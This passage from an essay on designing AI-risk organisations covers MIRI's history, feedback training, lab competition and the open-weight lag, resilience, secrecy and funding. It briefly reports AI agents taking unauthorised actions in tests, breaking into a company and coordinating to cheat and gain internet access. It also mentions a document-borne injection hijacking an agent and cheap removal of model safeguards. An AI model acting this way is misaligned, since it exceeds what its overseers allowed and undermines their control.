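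The economist Robin Hanson made a more general objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. People have always used tools to make better tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out, and he counted no more than three that had greatly changed the growth of the world economy. A team that keeps its tools to itself also has to outdo everyone else, while its rivals can buy and copy from each other. A team starting with one ten-thousandth of the world's research capacity would have to double its productivity more than 13 times to catch up, even if everyone else stopped improving.

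Events so far have favored Hanson's side. Eight people designed the transformer and four wrote the first GPT paper, so small groups did take decisive steps. But they worked inside a large industry and used chips, data and methods that other people had paid for. None of those groups could have finished the work alone, and the institute had much less money than the companies that employed them.

### Karnofsky's critique

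In 2010 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the charity recommender GiveWell, wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not think the institute was a good way to spend money on it. In an exchange published the next year (GiveWell, 2011), Jaan Tallinn defended the institute by quoting a Google researcher who thought AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn also hoped for practical safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to judge their value so early, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his worry.

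Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, set out three objections to its ideas:

- Even if the institute's team proved its AI friendly and 100 of the world's most suitable experts checked the proof, he thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90 per cent. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes.
- The institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool displays the answer and an agent carries it out. Google Maps recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like this, and that it would be far safer.
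- The institute's theory assumed a sudden jump to an AI with a fixed goal. He put the chance that its idea of "friendly" goals would turn out meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90 per cent. Some of its work seemed to him like designing Facebook before the internet existed.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the institute's management. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success. Its supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, and tended to blame other people's poor reasoning when their arguments failed to persuade. He also pointed to a theft of $118,803 in 2009, or 22 per cent of that year's budget. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and little on AI. For example, interview notes by Karnofsky (2011) record that Michael Vassar, one of the institute's leaders, was planning a panel of experts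 to settle questions about subjects such as diet. Karnofsky thought donors would help the institute's own mission more by withholding their money.

Muehlhauser, who later wrote the study that covers bioethics, had recently become the institute's director. He had reviewed a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that recent reforms included merging the institute's bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. He had no management experience, so he had read what experts advised and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of whom said nobody at the institute had asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run an organisation, and that loyal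 donors had kept the institute alive until it found someone who could.

He did not accept the argument about tools because he thought an AI powerful enough to plan for us would be dangerous if its mathematics were wrong, even if people called it a tool. A computer administrator in the same discussion doubted the argument for a more practical reason. When one of his programs answered questions reliably, he let it act on its answers to save himself work, so his tools tended to become agents.

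That is roughly what happened. ChatGPT began as a tool that wrote text for people to read, and within a few years companies were selling agents because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky had anticipated this reply. He wrote that if developers racing for power would build agents anyway, they would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the world would need security measures instead. Nobody has tested his first objection. His third has held up best, since developers train today's models on examples and human feedback instead of giving them a single formal goal to maximise.

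Karnofsky later helped lead Open Philanthropy, which became one of the institute's largest donors. One critic, discussing the AI safety retrospective *What just happened*, argues that if Open Philanthropy had given the institute more in 2016, the money would have funded an attempt to build friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher.

### The turn to mathematics

In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on mathematical research. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe open problems that other researchers could work on. The staff were also organising workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists.

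One such problem concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms, that an action is safe. It is designing a better successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor in advance, the first AI must prove that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The first AI would have to check each of its successor's actions itself or give the successor weaker axioms, which might have little strength left after several generations.

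MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, was about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it has no good way to describe a 60 per cent confidence in an unproved theorem. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a way to assign such probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against the probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow for practical use, and nobody trains today's models with it.

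From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy programme, much of which it kept secret. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Stopping was to their credit, since one argument for small teams had been that they would be willing to abandon a bad approach. But they had published so little of the research that outsiders couldn't have told them sooner that it was going badly.

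### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. By then its leaders expected AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI well before anyone knew how to control it. They turned to the public because they had become less hopeful about a technical solution and because people without technical training had reacted to their warnings better than they expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). That November the institute's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave evidence to a US Senate forum. His *Written statement* (2023) described MIRI as a research organisation, but within months it was putting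 policy and communications first.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company leaders would achieve more. A reader of the strategy update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the safety problem. Their failure is weak evidence that nobody can solve the problem, especially since many of them shared the same assumptions.

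In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached seventh on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, though they may have been polite because the book's promoters were asking. MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

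By 2026 money was no longer a serious constraint for MIRI, which had spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its winter appeal raised only $3.4 million of the $6 million it had asked for, but Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Hoping to reach people who don't yet worry about extinction from AI, MIRI also started a daily AI news service that covers jobs and privacy as well.

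No government has agreed to a halt. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who is sympathetic, told an online forum that Congress had not seriously discussed the threat. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), which quotes him, describes a June statement by Anthropic as more encouraging. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development.

Events in the summer of 2026 probably helped MIRI's cause more than any of its publications did. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during security tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In a post on the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. MIRI reports that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown. If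 officials look for a plan, MIRI's draft treaty may be useful, as the bioethicists' textbooks were. But the American doctors had left medical ethics to others, whereas AI companies lobby governments themselves and employ many people to work on safety.

### Safety as ordinary machine learning

Most of those employees belong to a tradition that began outside the institute, although the two overlapped. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which hardly mentioned superintelligence. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its instructions dealt only with dirt, or hide a mess instead of removing it. Machine-learning researchers could reproduce problems like these in small experiments and publish their progress at the usual conferences.

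One of the six, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a score, so that the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 73 per cent. The AI then learns to get high scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

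OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same technique, and every leading developer now trains its models on some form of feedback about which answers are better. No other idea from people worried about AI has spread so widely. The method also turned an awkward research model into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which brought in money for larger models. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots helpful, so someone would probably have found a way to do it even without any concern for safety.

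These researchers assumed that ordinary companies and laboratories would build advanced AI with ordinary methods, and they were right. This let them test their ideas on real systems, as Karnofsky had wanted. MIRI assumed for more than a decade that the decisive work would be mathematical and that a few people could do it, but companies have used little of its mathematics in the models they built. Its writing and conferences had more effect, drawing many people into the field and helping DeepMind find its first investors. The argument that MIRI sped up AI therefore applies more to its publicity than to its plan to build AI. A participant in the 2025 discussion makes this distinction and doubts that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a rival.

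The two traditions now disagree openly about whether to build superintelligence at all. Physicist Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes one camp that thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to get there first, and another that wants nobody to race. Safety researchers inside the companies can change how a model behaves, but they depend on employers who profit from the next model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were racing irresponsibly towards systems that could improve themselves. A machine-written OECD summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment work shared some of his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear way to make such systems safe. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI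 and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

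## How should a risk-focused organisation be designed?

An organisation that wants to make a technology safer has to estimate how many groups could build it. If only two or three could, the organisation's staff can get to know all of them. They can try to persuade the groups' leaders and funders, take jobs in the groups or, as Anthropic's founders did, start a rival that they expect to be more careful.

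If dozens of ordinary teams could build a transformative technology, a risk-focused organisation should work on things that every team uses or has to obey, such as safety tests, technical standards, professional training and law. It can also develop safety methods cheap enough for any team to adopt.

The John A. Hartford Foundation took this approach to American medicine, which in the early 1980s had too few specialists in old age. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, according to Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy. The foundation paid for training and research, and also worked with the people it funded to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams. This gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject without anyone having to persuade each one.

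A law can have even wider effects, but campaigners may not recognise which law will matter. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made American federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. Muehlhauser found that the big environmental organisations had almost no part in passing it and thought little of it at first. They later realised they could sue agencies that did the assessments badly, and these lawsuits became one of their most important tools.

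### How much delay comes from stopping one team?

Suppose n teams work independently and each succeeds at a constant rate of r a year. The average wait for the first success is 1/(nr) years. If one team stops, the average wait becomes 1/((n − 1)r) years, so the first success is delayed by an average of 1/(n(n − 1)r) years. The table uses a rate of 0.1, which means a team working alone would take ten years on average.

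| Number of teams | Average wait for the first success | Average wait with one team fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | 5 years | 20 months |
| 5 | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year 40 days | about 40 days |

With ten teams, stopping one at random causes only a short delay, mainly because there is only a one in ten chance that it would have been the first to succeed. If the organisation did stop that team, the other nine would need another 13 months on average.

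A rule that slows every team by a fifth has the same effect as stopping a fifth of the teams, so it is a better choice than stopping one team whenever there are more than five. With ten teams, the rule delays the first success by three months, more than twice the delay from stopping one team. With two teams, it delays the first success by 15 months, compared with five years from stopping one.

Real teams are not independent, and this can make the delay longer or shorter. Followers copy the leader's published work, so stopping the leader may slow them too. But the leader's employees may take their knowledge to a rival. If all the teams are waiting for the same missing part, as makers of virtual-reality headsets waited for cheap screens, stopping one of them may cause no delay.

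Teams also differ in strength. If one team succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year and nine others at 0.05 each, stopping the strong team delays the technology by 14 months on average, but stopping a weak one delays it by only three weeks. An organisation therefore needs to know how many teams there are and how money, equipment and skill are distributed among them.

### How far behind are the followers?

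In AI, we can partly measure the gap between leaders and followers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it, whereas companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a publicly available model with private weights had first reached that score.

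Most of the gaps were between two and six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

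Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. The gap may also vary by skill. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

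These gaps are short compared with the 13 months between the first and second success in the example with ten independent teams. The comparison is rough, because a test score isn't a single invention and the rate of 0.1 was arbitrary, but the short gaps fit the evidence that AI developers share methods, chips and data.

The lag is a rough estimate of how much time the world would gain if every company with private models stopped at once. Open-weight developers would reach the same level a few months later if they could manage without those companies, but they would take longer if they depend on the leaders' published methods or train on the leaders' models. Stopping only Anthropic or only OpenAI would probably gain less time, because the other would still be near the front.

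The lag also determines how much warning people get. A dangerous ability that appears in a leading public model may be available for anyone to download within three to ten months. That is long enough to fix a lot of software but usually too short to pass a law. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so their employees may get a longer warning than everyone else.

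### Should the priority be developers or resilience?

Some people in AI safety want to concentrate on a few frontier developers. Those companies see new dangers first, only their staff can change how a model is trained or hold back its release, and there are few decision-makers to persuade. The main alternative, which many plans rely on, is for the government to take charge. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), an essay on AI safety strategy, argues that the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic raised serious questions about whether the American government of 2026 would do so in the way the planners imagine. The essay still recommends a portfolio of strategies.

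The argument for concentrating on developers is strongest if the main danger is an AI system that escapes control while a leading company is training or testing it. The first such system would then matter most, and the people working on it would have the best chance of preventing a disaster. The argument is much weaker if the main danger is deliberate misuse, because a safeguard at one company protects the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without it.

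The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from what happens after an AI model is released. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to technologies that changed society, such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They think AI's effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by what AI can do.

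Kapoor and colleagues think that ignoring part of this picture leads to two opposite mistakes. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, so these critics see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to make AI fit them. For example, an AI company may promise rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask whether trials could safely be made faster.

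They say that making AI systems behave as intended is only one of many defences, and that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) applies this idea to American infrastructure, where it says companies are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

The physicist Michael Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion from a much more pessimistic starting point. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that any deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. For example, someone who learns to make a virus deliver gene therapy more effectively also learns something about making viruses more dangerous. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up such discoveries, and thinks it very likely that some will be cheap, easy to use and catastrophic.

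Nielsen therefore distinguishes safety that the market supplies from safety that it doesn't. Airlines lose customers and billions of dollars when aircraft crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. AI companies also have good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting people. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. He expects many of the dangers of advanced AI to be of this kind.

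He compares training a model to be safe with trying to make matches safe. Societies control fire through building codes, better materials, alarms and fire services, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support his conclusion that a powerful and stably aligned AI system is a contradiction in terms. Manufacturers did make matches safer in the nineteenth century, by moving one of the chemicals to the side of the box so that a match would not light by accident. This prevented many fires, though it did nothing to stop arsonists. Similarly, training AI models to behave well may be worth a lot even if it can't replace outside defences.

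Nielsen also disputes that technologies arrive in a nearly fixed order. Simple inventions may be close to inevitable, he says, but the number of possible technologies grows so fast that nobody will ever make most of them. Institutions can therefore affect which ones people find. This fits the evidence from multiples, but it offers less hope of influencing whether general AI is built, because several rich companies are already trying to build it.

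The short lag between leaders and followers favours resilience against misuse, but resilience can take a long time to build. A fire code, for example, takes decades to change a city's buildings. Nielsen observes that threats can appear as fast as technology develops, while defences often depend on slower institutions. An organisation that prefers resilience therefore has to start before the danger is obvious, probably with defences that would be useful anyway, such as more secure software and better disease detection.

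### Inside or outside the developers?

Employees of a developer can see unreleased models and test safety methods on them. Outsiders can criticise the company in public, advise a government without a conflict of interest, and develop methods for several companies at once. But they depend on what the company lets them see and publish, as METR did at Anthropic.

Employees' judgement may also change. Nielsen recalls a warning from Daniel Ellsberg, the official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, about people who gain access to secrets. At first they feel foolish for not having known. Then they think everyone without access is a fool, and eventually they can't learn from outsiders. Nielsen suspects this may be happening at frontier developers, though he offers no data. Pay and company shares also give employees a reason to believe that their work is safe.

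Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement because he feared that the long-run effects of AI might be terrible. He admits he has doubts about that decision, since working on the technology may be the only way to help it go well.

Nielsen compares two physicists who worked on the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project when it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, knowing that his departure would not affect whether the Allies built one. John Wheeler stayed, and later regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner, because his brother was killed in Italy in 1944. After an American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954 spread far more fallout than expected, the government denied having harmed the people of the Marshall Islands, and Rotblat proved it wrong in a published paper. He also co-founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists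 discussed nuclear dangers, and Nielsen credits these with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties. Governments had their own reasons to sign those treaties, so Rotblat's contribution is hard to judge. But his training as a nuclear physicist was probably more useful for safety after he left the bomb project.

AI safety has relied heavily on insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes years of quiet work in companies, governments and think tanks, followed by a recent turn to public campaigns. It quotes a Social Change Lab report that called most earlier advocacy slow and "disconnected from broader public energy".

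People can also do useful work outside AI developers and campaigns. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* recommends working at companies that use AI models and at bodies that write security guidance for them, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. People there deal with problems that arise when a model has real permissions and access to real data, such as a hidden instruction in a document hijacking an agent. Guidance from these bodies can reach users of every developer's models.

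Counterfactual impact should guide the choice. If a company would have hired an equally careful researcher anyway, the person who takes the job adds little. A qualified auditor with no financial tie to any developer may be harder to replace.

### What should an organisation keep secret?

Secrecy delays the spread of a discovery only until someone else publishes it, as Szilard found. In a crowded field like AI, that delay may be a few months.

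Sometimes even a hint is enough to spread dangerous knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark in 1974, at least two people worked out plausible designs, according to Nielsen. They could not build them because governments still control the nuclear material fairly well. When knowledge is bound to spread, it may be better to control access to a scarce ingredient.

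Nielsen removed a section about particular viruses from the published version of his talk. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place. The drawback is that readers can dismiss a vague warning as unconvincing, even though they would call a detailed one irresponsible.

An organisation has to decide what to keep secret before it releases a model's weights, because it can't take them back. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. The model did very badly when asked to produce human viruses, but its developers warned that further training might undo this protection. In 2023 a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing the safeguards from an open language model cost only a few hundred dollars.

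Secrecy also protects bad research from criticism, as it did at MIRI. Safety methods are usually worth publishing, because other developers can't adopt methods they don't know about. But these methods can also make AI more profitable, as training on human feedback did. A reasonable compromise is to withhold instructions for causing harm, publish failures and general arguments, and set a date for reconsidering anything kept private.

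### Experts or committed outsiders?

Experts know what is feasible, and their colleagues listen to them. Both advantages helped the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA agree on rules quickly. Committed outsiders are more likely to take up a subject that a profession neglects, as the bioethicists did. But established scientists may shut out those outsiders who seek publicity before they have technical results.

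Training can also affect which dangers a person finds believable. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suspects that many economists dismiss the risk of extinction because they have little feeling for how much power is hidden in the physical world. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity. These are his impressions rather than survey findings, but an organisation that hires from only one field could easily share that field's blind spots.

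Henry Manne found a way to bring an outside idea into an established profession. From the 1970s he ran courses that taught economics to American law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, including two who later sat on the Supreme Court. He also arranged for economics students to take law degrees. Of 33 such students, 16 became academics, mostly in law schools. The courses were popular because they were interesting, not because the judges had joined a cause. Attendance doesn't show that a judge decided cases differently, but Manne had at least reached the people who would apply his ideas.

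### One large bet or several?

Manne belonged to a movement that wanted to make American law more conservative. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose 2008 history Muehlhauser summarises, found that most of the movement's early projects failed. The first conservative public-interest law firms each served one region and became close to local businesses. Those businesses supported free markets only until a government favour would help them, and the firms achieved little.

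In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything the movement had built. Several foundations then stopped funding the activities he had attacked and supported new organisations instead. These included the Federalist Society, which is a network of law students and lawyers, and firms that specialised in particular legal issues. The new firms won important Supreme Court cases, which the earlier ones had rarely done.

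The main patrons of the conservative legal movement ran their foundations for decades. According to Philanthropy Daily, they gave small grants to many people, knowing that most would fail. Teles calls this spread betting. The movement succeeded even though liberal legal work had far more money, as Levine notes in *Steve Teles’ The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The patrons also backed ideas that contradicted each other, such as economic analysis of law and religious conservatism.

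This is one successful movement, and people don't write such histories about patrons who funded a range of efforts and failed. Corporations also paid for part of it. Muehlhauser thinks the related movement for free-market economics succeeded largely because its ideas benefited businesses and wealthy people. An organisation that wants to restrain a profitable technology can't expect the same help.

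Mutually inconsistent bets have an advantage, however, because they are less likely to fail together. If ten independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, as in the example of the ARPA manager. If they instead all rely on one assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each has a 20 per cent chance of success if it is true and none if it is false, each project still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45 per cent. Ten AI safety projects that all expect the same company to stay in the lead share this weakness, even if they differ in other ways.

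This may soon become a bigger problem. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of frontier developers to become very rich as their companies go public, and many to spend money on AI safety. He doubts this money will do American politics much good as things stand. Such donors are likely to have similar views about AI, and may still own shares in the companies an organisation needs to criticise. A small grant from someone with different assumptions could therefore be more useful than its size suggests.

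### When should a project stop?

A project should have a rule for stopping, but the right rule depends on how soon a good project would show results. Suppose an approach to a technical problem has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound approach has a 30 per cent chance each year of producing a clear result. After five years with no result, the chance that the approach is sound falls to 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 1), or 14 per cent. If a political campaign starts with the same 50 per cent chance of being sound, but a sound campaign has only a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year, five years without one lower the chance that it is sound only to 44 per cent.

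In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Mark Schmitt explain why campaigns are so hard to judge by their results. American campaigners for health reform and for limits on carbon emissions both spent years and huge sums, built broad coalitions and won over some large businesses. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A cause can also make no visible progress for decades and then suddenly advance.

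They advise funders to judge all their grants together, over the longest practical period, and to ask whether each organisation adapts well to events. Opponents also change their tactics, so a detailed plan with yearly targets may be less safe than it looks. Judging grants this way gives funders a lot of discretion, and a persuasive leader could take advantage of that to excuse continued failure. Technical projects can be tested more strictly, and the ARPA model lets managers end weak ones early.

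A rule works best if the staff write it before they begin, when they have less to lose by being honest. They might include the result they expect within three years, the evidence that would change their minds, and who, other than the project's leader, will decide. Campaigners could use the same rule with a longer deadline and ask whether they have learned something or gained capable allies, even if no law has changed.

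### Keeping a mission while accepting criticism

A clear mission helps an organisation keep going when nobody else cares about its subject, but its members may also come to treat their first plan as part of the mission. The Federalist Society avoided this. It held regular debates, and over several decades conservative lawyers repeatedly changed their theory of how judges should read the Constitution while still aiming to make the law more conservative. They dropped judicial restraint and strict construction, then the framers' original intent, and settled on the original meaning of the words.

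Horowitz was a useful critic because he shared the movement's aims and his readers controlled its money. A critic who rejects the aims is easier to ignore, and a junior employee may be afraid to speak. An organisation could pay a knowledgeable person who doesn't depend on it for a living to write the strongest case against its plan. It could then send that case to its funders and publish a reply. Critics who reject the aims still deserve a hearing, because they are the most likely to notice a mistaken assumption that everyone inside shares.

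Some people in AI safety already criticise their own plans in public. *Have we already lost?* (2026) compares the AI safety community's position in April 2026 with its plan of two years earlier and finds the situation much worse, though not hopeless. Such a review is most useful if the old plan was specific enough for people to tell where it was wrong.

Funders can change an organisation's mission more thoroughly than critics can. The early conservative law firms lost their independence to the businesses that funded them, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's money. A risk-focused organisation can limit this danger by staying small enough to survive the loss of its largest donor, or by refusing money from the companies it assesses. Both choices restrict what it can do, and the second could rule out many of the new donors Leicht describes.

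Teles found that existing organisations and leaders seldom changed much, even when their failures were obvious. New organisations made the important changes, and the old ones followed much later or not at all. A funder who cares more about reducing a danger than about preserving a particular institution should therefore keep some money for that institution's successor.
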